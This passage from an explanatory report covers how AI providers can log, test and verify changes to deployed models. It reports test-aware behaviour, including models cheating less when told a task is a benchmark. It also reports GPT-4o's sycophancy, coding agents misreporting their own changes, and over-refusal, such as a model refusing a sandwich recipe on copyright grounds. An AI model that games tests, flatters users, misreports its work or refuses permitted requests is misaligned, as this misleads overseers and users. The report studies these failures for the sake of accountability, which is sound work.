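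The first row matters because testing one part, or the whole system in a different setting, can produce a very different result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and compared it with a model trained on correct answers to the same questions. With step-by-step reasoning on, the two models were equally likely, within the margin of error, to turn down offers of extra resources or power for themselves. With reasoning off, the harmfully trained model turned them down 30 percentage points less often. It gave harmful medical advice 2 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off.

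Kaplan caused this drift on purpose in a small model, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems. Even a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, which suggests that switching reasoning off is riskier than shortening it. A provider that tests only with reasoning on has no evidence of how the model behaves for customers who turn it off.

Results by topic also make an entry informative, because a combined score may not show a change in a single topic. When Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run, the combined score did not change, although the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

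### Comparing versions question by question

If the old version scores 80 per cent on one set of questions and the new version scores 77 per cent on another, the second set may simply have been harder. A paired evaluation avoids this by giving both versions the same questions and comparing them one question at a time. The statistics are much older than language models, but the usual reference for applying them to AI tests is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For each question, the tester calculates

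*d = new version's score − old version's score*

and then averages *d* over all *n* questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that average, is

*standard error = √(variance of d ÷ n)*

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average difference in score between the two versions. If the versions had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error would usually be larger, at √(SE²old + SE²new). Pairing the results by question reduces the standard error whenever both versions tend to do badly on the same questions, as two versions of one product nearly always do.

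When answers are scored as right or wrong, the variance depends on *L*, the share of questions that were answered correctly before but not now, and *G*, the share answered correctly now but not before.

*variance of d = L + G − (L − G)²*

Suppose an update truly lowers accuracy by 3 points, and 10 per cent of questions change between right and wrong. Then 6.5 per cent of questions are lost, 3.5 per cent are gained, and the variance is 0.0991. Whether the test finds the drop depends on its length:

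| Questions | Standard error | Chance of detecting the 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.2 points | 27% |
| 860 | 1.1 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 85% |

With 200 questions, the provider would miss the drop almost three times out of four. The middle row comes from the formula for planning a test:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d ÷ (smallest drop worth detecting)²*

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detection. If the two versions score 80 and 77 per cent and their results are not paired, the provider would need about 2,900 questions for each version. Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest change that a finished test would probably have detected, which is 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many questions.

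Asking each question several times also helps. Miller splits the variance of *d* into two parts, the variation in the real difference between the versions from question to question and the randomness of individual answers. Repetition reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test could detect was 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, because this changes the system under test and can sometimes make the scores noisier.

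A large number of questions can also give a false impression of precision. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, so a version that misunderstands the passage gets them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping on one such test, the standard error tripled. On MGSM, which translates the same 250 maths questions into several languages to make 2,500, it nearly doubled. An entry should therefore give the number of independent groups as well as the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does the arithmetic for paired comparisons with grouped questions.

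Splitting the results by topic makes each result less precise. If the 1,000 questions above cover ten topics equally, the test can reliably detect only drops of about 9 points in any one topic. Ten separate comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A provider that reports the worst topic should say how many topics it looked at.

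### "No regression found" and "any regression is smaller than X"

Suppose a provider runs 200 questions, and the new version loses 11 and gains 9. The observed drop is 1 point, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of 5.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The provider can truthfully write "no significant regression found", even though the update may have cost 5 points. A more useful entry would give the largest drop that the data leave plausible:

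*largest plausible drop = observed drop + 1.645 × standard error*

In this example, the upper limit on the drop in score is 4.7 points, with 95 per cent confidence. (The multiplier is smaller than 1.96 because only a drop matters.) If the provider had run 1,000 questions with the same proportions lost and gained, the limit would be 2.6 points. Neither test would show a significant regression, but the longer one would also rule out drops between 2.6 and 4.7 points.

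Kaplan reports the smallest changes its tests could reliably detect, and its results show why these limits are needed. In one test of 35 harmful requests, training on correct medical advice reduced the model's refusals from 87 to 79 per cent. The test could not distinguish this drop from chance, because it could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Anthropic's internal tests also found no regression before it added the word limits that it later linked to a 3 per cent drop. Its account does not give the smallest drop those tests could have detected.

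Showing that an update's drop in accuracy is within a tighter limit takes more test questions. If an update has no real effect on accuracy but 10 per cent of questions still change between right and wrong, the provider needs about 690 questions for a good chance of showing that any drop is under 3 points, and about 6,200 to show that it is under 1 point. The provider should choose the limit before the test, because otherwise it can look at the result and declare whatever limit the update meets.

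### Rare failures

If a test finds no failures at all, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which is plainly too optimistic. A simple rule works better:

*largest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials*

If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a service that handles a million such requests a week could still have up to 100 failures a week. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

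Comparing two versions is even harder, because detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 trials of each. For severe but rare failures, a provider can more realistically report in an entry an upper limit on the new version's failure rate than claim that the rate has not changed.

Misses by a safety classifier are more common, so measuring them takes a manageable number of prompts. Distinguishing a 95 per cent catch rate from a 90 per cent one takes about 430 harmful prompts per version, if each version is tested on different prompts. For entry B, the provider can score one set of prompts and apply both thresholds to the scores. If the true rise in misses is 5 percentage points, 430 prompts would typically give an estimate between 3 and 7 points.

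### Certified no-regression verdicts

Providers usually watch results as they arrive and stop when the results look clear enough, rather than fixing a sample size in advance. Stopping this way makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method that stays valid however often the provider checks the results.

A provider can run the old and new models on the same live traffic while showing users only one model's answers. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than the share of requests on which they disagree. The provider can measure that share without knowing any correct answers. If it can show that the models disagree on less than 1 per cent of requests, it has also shown that any drop in accuracy is under 1 percentage point.

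If they disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements. The method gives more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen, and updates an interval for the change in error rate. Another model may suggest which disagreements to check first. Bad suggestions waste effort, but the result is still valid. The result is invalid if cases are chosen because users complained about them, since the outcome then influences the sample.

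The audit ends in one of two verdicts. "Safe" means that any loss is smaller than a stated tolerance, and "regression" means that there is some loss. If the tolerance is 1 point, an update that causes a loss of half a point could correctly receive either verdict, depending on which the evidence supports first. An update judged "safe" may therefore still be slightly worse than the version it replaced.

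Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models with known differences. In the main set of 4,290 simulated audits, the interval missed the true value once. The method flagged 651 of the 660 audits in which true accuracy had dropped by 2 points or more, and it flagged none in which the new model was as good as the old one. At a tolerance of 1 point, 56 per cent of acceptable updates passed without any labels. The rest disagreed with the old model too often to pass this way and needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a method that labels all traffic alike.

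Two changes that a log might describe as an "efficiency improvement" had different effects on accuracy, which bears on entry C. Storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save money, usually made no difference, but simplifying the weights of the model's final stage lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

Each audit produces an evidence record containing the tolerance, the confidence level, the final intervals, the verdict, when the audit stopped, how many labels it used and how it chose them, and a table of results for separate groups of traffic. Someone else can use the logged data to recalculate the point at which the evidence became sufficient, but this doesn't show that the provider really ran the test.

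The method needs answers that are definitely right or wrong, so it doesn't cover an assistant's open-ended replies that a person or another model has to judge. The language models in the tests had at most 1.4 billion parameters and sorted text into categories. The guarantee assumes steady traffic. Under sudden artificial shifts, the basic version's intervals missed the changing target value in 16 per cent of audits, instead of the guaranteed maximum of 5 per cent. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 requests reduced this to 6.5 per cent.

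A safety classifier suits the method better because it either blocks a request or doesn't. But overall accuracy would be the wrong measure for entry B. In the earlier example of a million weekly requests, the new threshold let through twice as many harmful requests but cut total errors by three-quarters, so the change would easily receive a "safe" verdict. To prevent this, the provider would have to weight each miss much more heavily than a wrongful block, or audit a separate set of harmful requests.

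### Small losses that add up

A provider that runs 20 independent audits, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false verdict, has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false verdict. Balachandran therefore sets an error budget for the whole series. If the budget is 5 per cent, the first audit might get 3 per cent, the second 0.76, the third 0.34 and the tenth 0.03. The shares shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds 5 per cent, however many updates follow. Later audits need more labels, but the tenth needs only about twice as many as the first.

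The budget limits false verdicts but not the total loss that can build up across correct ones. Suppose each of ten updates lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, and the tolerance is 1 point. All ten "safe" verdicts are correct, but the tenth version is 8 points less accurate than the original. Balachandran's argument that the budget rules out this kind of gradual decline holds only for losses above the tolerance. The method's own results include small real losses that it correctly passed.

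The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. If the provider allows a total loss of 2 points from the baseline, the third update in this example exceeds that limit with a loss of 2.4 points. The log should identify the baseline and record any decision to replace it, because a provider that resets the baseline with every update is again comparing each version only with its predecessor.

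Keeping an old version running for comparison costs money. The provider could instead save that version's answers to a fixed set of questions, but developers who see the same test many times tend to tune the product to it. Mixing fixed and fresh questions would help, as long as the old version is still available to answer the fresh ones.

### How long a result stays true

Since July 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit of AI tools that employers use in hiring, and an employer can rely on the result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether audit results for commercial language models last that long.

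In the study, Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university to signal gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education. Each model answered 5,400 times per pitch, 25 times for each of 216 kinds of founder. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, totalling 248,400 calls.

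Only one of the four original models, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route after a year. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, but the pattern of bias had changed. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. An advantage for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Across all nine measured effects, chance would produce a change this large about once in 200 audits. Five weeks later, the advantage for elite universities had hardly changed.

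The case for expiry rests on the overall pattern, because the evidence for any single effect is weaker. No individual change was statistically significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of founder names and for testing nine effects. The 2025 run did not record which model had answered, and the outputs can't show whether OpenAI had changed the model or only how it was served.

Replacement models differed more clearly. DeepSeek's 2025 model agreed to fund founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and for its successor the gap was 33 points. Among the founders it funded, however, the successor favored elite graduates much less in the amounts it gave than the 2025 model had. An auditor who relied on the old result would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts and missed most of it. The successor came a year later, so time and replacement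 may both have contributed to these differences.

The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. The bias favoured elite universities in all 16 runs on the main pitch. A regulator can therefore still use an old audit to decide what to look for, even when its figures no longer describe the product.

No provider's stated notice period was as long as a year, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a shutdown instead of the six stated in their policies. Facchini recommends auditing a model again whenever it changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and recording the version with every response. A configuration log could trigger these audits if it covers all the layers that affect the result. When a new entry changes part of the tested system, the log should mark earlier results as out of date until the provider has repeated at least a short version of the test.

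### Models that recognise tests

Even a recent, well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Monitoring the model in real use may not make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release testing indicates that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

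A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests of AI agents and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose moved its score substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

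Pairing removes this error only if the test affects both versions in the same way. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that it may not. The task gave a model an opportunity to cheat, and some runs began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 from 57 to 53 per cent, and by Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. A log entry for the update could show a fall of 23 points without the line or 46 points with it. The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

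An entry should report how much noticing a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model notices. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a reader can't correct the safety results for the effect.

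A provider could run the same questions with and without a cue that they are a test, and report both results for each version. It could also compare test results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. For entry A, if privacy rules permit, it could put a sample of real questions about medication doses to the assistant with and without the new sentence. The comparison would still be paired, and the questions would contain fewer cues that they are a test.

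## What written reasons and summaries of a change add

Test results cover only the effects somebody thought to measure. A log entry can also include a rationale, which gives the provider's reason for the change and the effect it expects, and a semantic summary, which describes in plain language how the system's behaviour now differs. For entry A, the rationale might be that people had been giving children adult doses of painkillers, and that the provider expects more of them to ask a pharmacist first. The semantic summary might be that nearly all answers about doses now mention a pharmacist, and that about one in thirty no longer states the dose.

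The provider can write a rationale before changing anything, but it has to look at the new system's answers to write a semantic summary. If the provider writes only that an update "improves" answers, readers can't tell whether anyone has looked at the new ones.

### Turning a reason into a prediction

Suppose the provider had explained entry B as "improves helpfulness and safety". Hardly any test result could contradict this, because the provider could point to helpfulness if the system blocked fewer harmless requests and to safety if it blocked more harmful ones. The provider would probably write the same sentence about a good change and a bad one, so a reader learns no more about the risk of harm from it than from a bare hash. The claim about safety is also odd for a change that only lets more requests through.

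A checkable rationale would name the direction and size of the expected effect, the people affected and the result that would count as failure:

"The classifier wrongly blocks 2.0 per cent of harmless requests, many of them questions about health. We expect the new threshold to reduce this to 1.0 per cent or less, and we expect at least half of the newly allowed harmless requests to be about health. We expect the miss rate, now 5.0 per cent, to rise by no more than 3 percentage points overall and no more than 5 in any topic or language. If it exceeds either limit, we will restore the old threshold within a week."

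The invented test of entry B in the previous section would give these verdicts:

| Prediction | Test result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks fall to 1.0% or less | 0.5% | Right |
| At least half of the harmless requests released are about health | Not reported | Unknown |
| Misses rise by no more than 3 points overall | Up 5 points | Wrong |
| Misses rise by no more than 5 points in any topic or language | Up 9 points for cyberattacks and 10 for Swahili | Wrong |

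The confidence intervals are entirely above the limits, so the provider could not easily blame chance. Readers would then know to look for an entry restoring the old threshold within a week.

The provider can show that it chose these limits before seeing the results by logging the rationale, or a hash of it, before running the test.

The motive is harder to check than the expected effect. No outside test can show whether the provider raised the threshold to help people with health questions or to stop losing customers, though a regulator could compare the stated reason with internal messages.

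### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced improvements to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in its release notes. It had adjusted when the model saved memories, improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics, and made "subtle changes" so that it would be more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI was not sharing new benchmarks because the improvements were hard to quantify.

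OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". Instead, the model flattered people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

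Before release, automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite a few testers' unease.

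By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, a process that took about 24 hours. The release notes record the reversal on 29 April but have no entry for Sunday's prompt edit.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but caused problems in combination. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

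Neither account gives reason to think OpenAI misstated its purpose. The company wanted a more helpful personality but was wrong about the effect of its changes. A verifier should therefore test a rationale even when the provider is plainly sincere.

A more detailed description would have made this change easier to test. The description "more intuitive and effective" doesn't suggest any particular test. Someone who knew that OpenAI had begun to reward thumbs-up ratings might have guessed that the model would flatter people, and could have checked in an afternoon by asking its opinion of some bad ideas. The testers' unease would also have been useful to record.

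OpenAI admitted that its release notes had said too little, and promised to explain known limitations when it announced updates, even subtle ones. It did so for a voice update in June 2025. The notes on updates to its Instant models in February, March and May 2026 list no known limitations, but some of these notes are easier to check than others. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which anyone can count. A month earlier it had described GPT-5.2 Instant's answers as "more measured and grounded in tone", which is much harder to test.

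### How well people describe their own changes

Most of the evidence on human-written summaries comes from ordinary software. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) read 1,597 commit messages from five Java projects to check whether each explained what had changed and why. On average, about 44 per cent omitted one or both: 28 per cent omitted only the reason, 12 per cent omitted only the description of the change, and about 4 per cent omitted both, as in "minor changes in test".

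Tian and colleagues judged messages leniently, accepting a link to a discussion as a reason and requiring none where the reason was obvious, as with a corrected spelling mistake. They also chose popular projects with many contributors, expecting to find good messages there, so messages elsewhere may well be worse. Developers seem to explain prompt changes even less often, judging by the commit messages that Tafreshipour and colleagues examined.

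Release notes are meant for users, and their most common fault is leaving things out. *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) analysed 909 problems and requests that people had posted about release notes. Of the 251 that concerned content, 157 were about completeness and 94 about errors, and about half of the errors were faulty links. The information most often missing was a warning that an update would break other people's software. These counts may understate how much more common omissions are than errors, because omissions are harder for readers to notice than dead links.

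Important changes can also be hard to find in a complete note. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, once mistakenly listed under "other" two features that it was phasing out. Many notes also leave out reasons as a matter of style. *SmartNote* (2025), which presents a tool for writing release notes, cites research that found three styles. Some writers list the titles of the changes, some reword them to make them easier to read, and some add the reasons and likely impact.

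AI providers may also not know what to write about a change. In August 2024, OpenAI told users it would like to explain exactly how a new version of GPT-4o answered differently, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

### Summaries of a diff by language models

A language model can summarise a diff in seconds, as one does for Willison's copies of the Claude prompts. The best evidence on the accuracy of such summaries comes from coding agents, which describe their own work in pull requests (proposed code changes that somebody reviews before accepting).

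Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents matched the code. The score was based on whether the description was long enough for the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the type of task. It flagged 1.7 per cent of the descriptions as clearly at odds with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot.

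The true rate could be higher, because the score caught only 55 per cent of the clear mismatches in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. About a quarter of its flags were wrong. In 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly inaccurate, the main problem was most often a claim about a change the agent had not made (45 per cent). Another 22 per cent left out significant changes, and 19 per cent were placeholders or generic text.

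Language models may therefore invent changes more often than people do, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues counted problems that people had reported, while Gong and colleagues found many of their cases with a score designed to detect claims about unchanged files. Some invented changes are easy to catch, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty.

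*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result: agents' descriptions matched the code slightly better than people's did on one measure of similarity in meaning (0.94 against 0.93). But such measures mainly test whether a description is about the right subject, so a summary of entry B that said the filter had become stricter would probably score well. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits better than people did, but people summarised whole pull requests better. A provider that uses a model to write its summaries should therefore log small changes separately and have a person check the summary of a large release.

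### Comparing two versions' answers

A provider can describe how the behaviour changed, instead of how the text changed, by collecting answers from both versions and having another model look for differences. This method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which differences to look for, so it might have suited the GPT-4o update.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge model checked each sentence on 500 new prompts, which gave two measures:

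*frequency = share of prompts on which one model shows the behaviour more than the other*

*accuracy = share of those prompts on which it is the model that the sentence names*

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent. An accurate sentence may rarely apply, so its frequency matters too. For example, one of the models, trained on risky financial advice, gave harmful advice more often than the original. The sentence describing this change was 100 per cent accurate but applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4 per cent).

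Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. They confirmed by counting that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share containing typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. A second method, which looks for text features that are more common in one model's answers, detected the increase in tables but described it as more use of the pipe and hyphen characters. That description is correct, but a hospital would find "uses more tables" more helpful.

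Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their system sorts prompts by topic. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers, one from each version, and proposes one description of the difference. A second model then reads new answers one at a time, without being told which version produced them, and scores how well each fits the description. The system keeps a description only if the scores separate the two versions well enough, and it limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent.

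In one test, the researchers gave a copy of Gemini an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, which makes the test similar to entry A. The system identified the persona in every run, on average from 65 per cent of the unrelated topics.

The system also found side effects that a log entry would probably have missed. Pope and colleagues used a technique for editing individual facts to change ten of them in a small Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then tended to describe entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. A truthful log entry might have read "edited ten facts", which would have given readers no reason to expect these side effects.

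The method seems to report few differences that don't exist. Pope and colleagues examined a model altered to forget the Harry Potter books, and none of 135 proposed descriptions passed the check on prompts about personality and values. On prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and they described vaguer and less accurate answers. A description that passes can still be partly wrong, because it often combines several differences and only has to distinguish the versions when taken as a whole. A provider should split the description into separate claims and test each one before logging it.

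Both methods miss behaviour that rarely appears in the answers. A change that affects one prompt in 1,000 would appear about once in the set Kempf and colleagues used, which is too seldom to form a pattern. They also tested a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, but neither method found the assumption because the model never stated it in answer to those prompts. A summary should therefore list the prompts it is based on, since "no other differences found" means little without them.

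*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mentions that a tester can make a new model's rare behaviour easier to see by exaggerating the differences between its scores for each possible next word and the old model's. The rare behaviour then appears more often.

### Comparing internal activity

Anyone with access to the weights can also compare what happens inside the two models, which is called model diffing. (Kempf and colleagues also use the term for comparing models' answers.) In principle, the internal comparison could reveal an assumption that never appears in a model's answers.

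In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) run the same text through two models and record the activity in their middle layers. They then train a separate program, a crosscoder, to reconstruct both recordings from a dictionary of recurring patterns, called features. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that the models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A language model describes each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. To check a description, the researchers turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's answers change as expected.

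In one comparison, the researchers discovered a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for copyrighted text but mostly invented the text.

Most of the features in the reserved parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for finding leads. The results also vary between training runs. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in Alibaba's Qwen model in all five runs, but narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three.

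The paper suggests that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. In preliminary experiments, the new crosscoder sometimes worked poorly when comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself, the comparison that most entries about new weights would need. Other forms of model diffing have worked on such pairs, and Anthropic used one to track how, during training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of being tested. Model diffing would not help with entry B, because the main model's internal activity is the same at both thresholds.

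### Naming the clause that a change affects

A list of differences doesn't show which ones the provider intended. To find out, a reader can consult the provider's behaviour specification (or model spec), which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes that developers report how well their models follow each part of the specification. Before a release, the developer would publish a test result for every behaviour, or explain why there is none. After release, it would publish results from real use and describe serious violations, perhaps linking each clause to the incidents that involved it. It would also explain its procedures, such as who is responsible for ensuring that models follow the specification.

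Chan's proposal could have exposed the gap in OpenAI's testing in April 2025. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have had to disclose the missing test before releasing the update.

In a configuration log, the semantic summary could name the clauses that a change affects. Suppose that the hypothetical provider's specification has one clause against helping with cyberattacks and another against refusing harmless requests. In the invented test results for entry B, the filter's adherence to the first clause fell from 95 to 86 per cent, while its adherence to the second rose from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent. If the summary included these figures, readers would see that the change traded one of the provider's own commitments against another.

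Chan acknowledges several weaknesses. Outsiders may be unable to confirm the figures, and the difference between 95 and 98 per cent adherence may not mean much. Some behaviours, such as balancing two competing principles, are hard to score. A provider is also unlikely to publish a clause describing objectionable behaviour, such as a model's secret loyalty to its maker, so good scores would not rule it out.

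Pressure to report high scores could also lead providers to make clauses vaguer or remove them. A provider that weakened its clause on cyberattacks could report better adherence even if the assistant's answers stayed the same. Specifications change often enough for this to matter, and OpenAI's release notes record a revision as recently as 18 August 2026. Each entry should therefore identify the version of the specification its scores are based on, and the log should record changes to the specification as well as to the system.

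## Checking that the attached evidence is true

A provider could attach an excellent test report to entry B and still mislead readers. It might have tested last month's classifier, tested the right one and then served another, or made up the numbers. The signature on the entry doesn't rule out any of these. A verifier also needs a binding, a checkable link between the test result and the configuration that users get.

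### What has to match

A binding compares hashes from three places. The tester hashes the configuration under test and includes that hash in the signed result. The log entry contains the hash of the configuration the provider says it is deploying. The server that answers requests attests to the hash of what it has loaded. If all three hashes match, the score describes the system in use.

The hash has to cover every layer that could affect the result. For entry B, a hash of the main model's weights would not distinguish the two thresholds, because the weights are the same at both. The provider could write a manifest, a short file that lists the hashes of the weights, system prompt, classifier and serving build along with the thresholds, routing rules and default settings. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would change the manifest's hash, so a result obtained at 0.50 would no longer match it.

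*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a manifest for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The agency logs the hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric, prompt and software in advance, and keeps their contents secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. Bicakci prefers that an independent body maintain the manifest, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest.

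A model's name is a poor substitute for a hash. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a safety claim "bound" if later readers can reliably work out from the model's name which configuration it concerns. They tested whether OpenAI's system_fingerprint field could identify the configuration. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, using the same prompt and settings each time. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Even for the most consistent name, a dated version of GPT-4o, the most common fingerprint appeared in only 18.8 per cent of answers.

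OpenAI does not document exactly what the field covers, so many of these differences may be harmless. But a tester who had recorded one fingerprint could not have relied on getting the same configuration again. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

A LessWrong post, *the name is not the model*, describes two routes to a model that reported the same version on both. About a tenth of the model's refusals on one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt, while none did on the other. A customer can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer supplied it.

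Outsiders can look for changes without the provider's help by regularly sending the same questions and comparing the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis expect this to catch many accidental changes, but a provider that recognises the questions could tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Attestation avoids that problem but requires the provider's cooperation.

### How often providers supply the link

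In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall measured how much of this chain the public can see. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

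| What the provider does publicly | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety test figures | 7 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Allows outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
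| Lets an outsider trace an answer back to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The number of behaviour changes is uncertain because the study gives two figures in the same sentence and none of its tables shows which is correct.

Anthropic partly identifies what it evaluated. It says it tested the released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those figures are a sensible estimate of the worst case, but they don't describe the version customers use. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the company's API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't explain how these names correspond.

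Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models behind a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not use, so a refusal rate measured on one may not hold on the other. Of the seven hosts in the study, Replicate has the best system for binding. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can return to the same one. Without attestation, though, customers still have to trust the host to run the files that the hash identifies.

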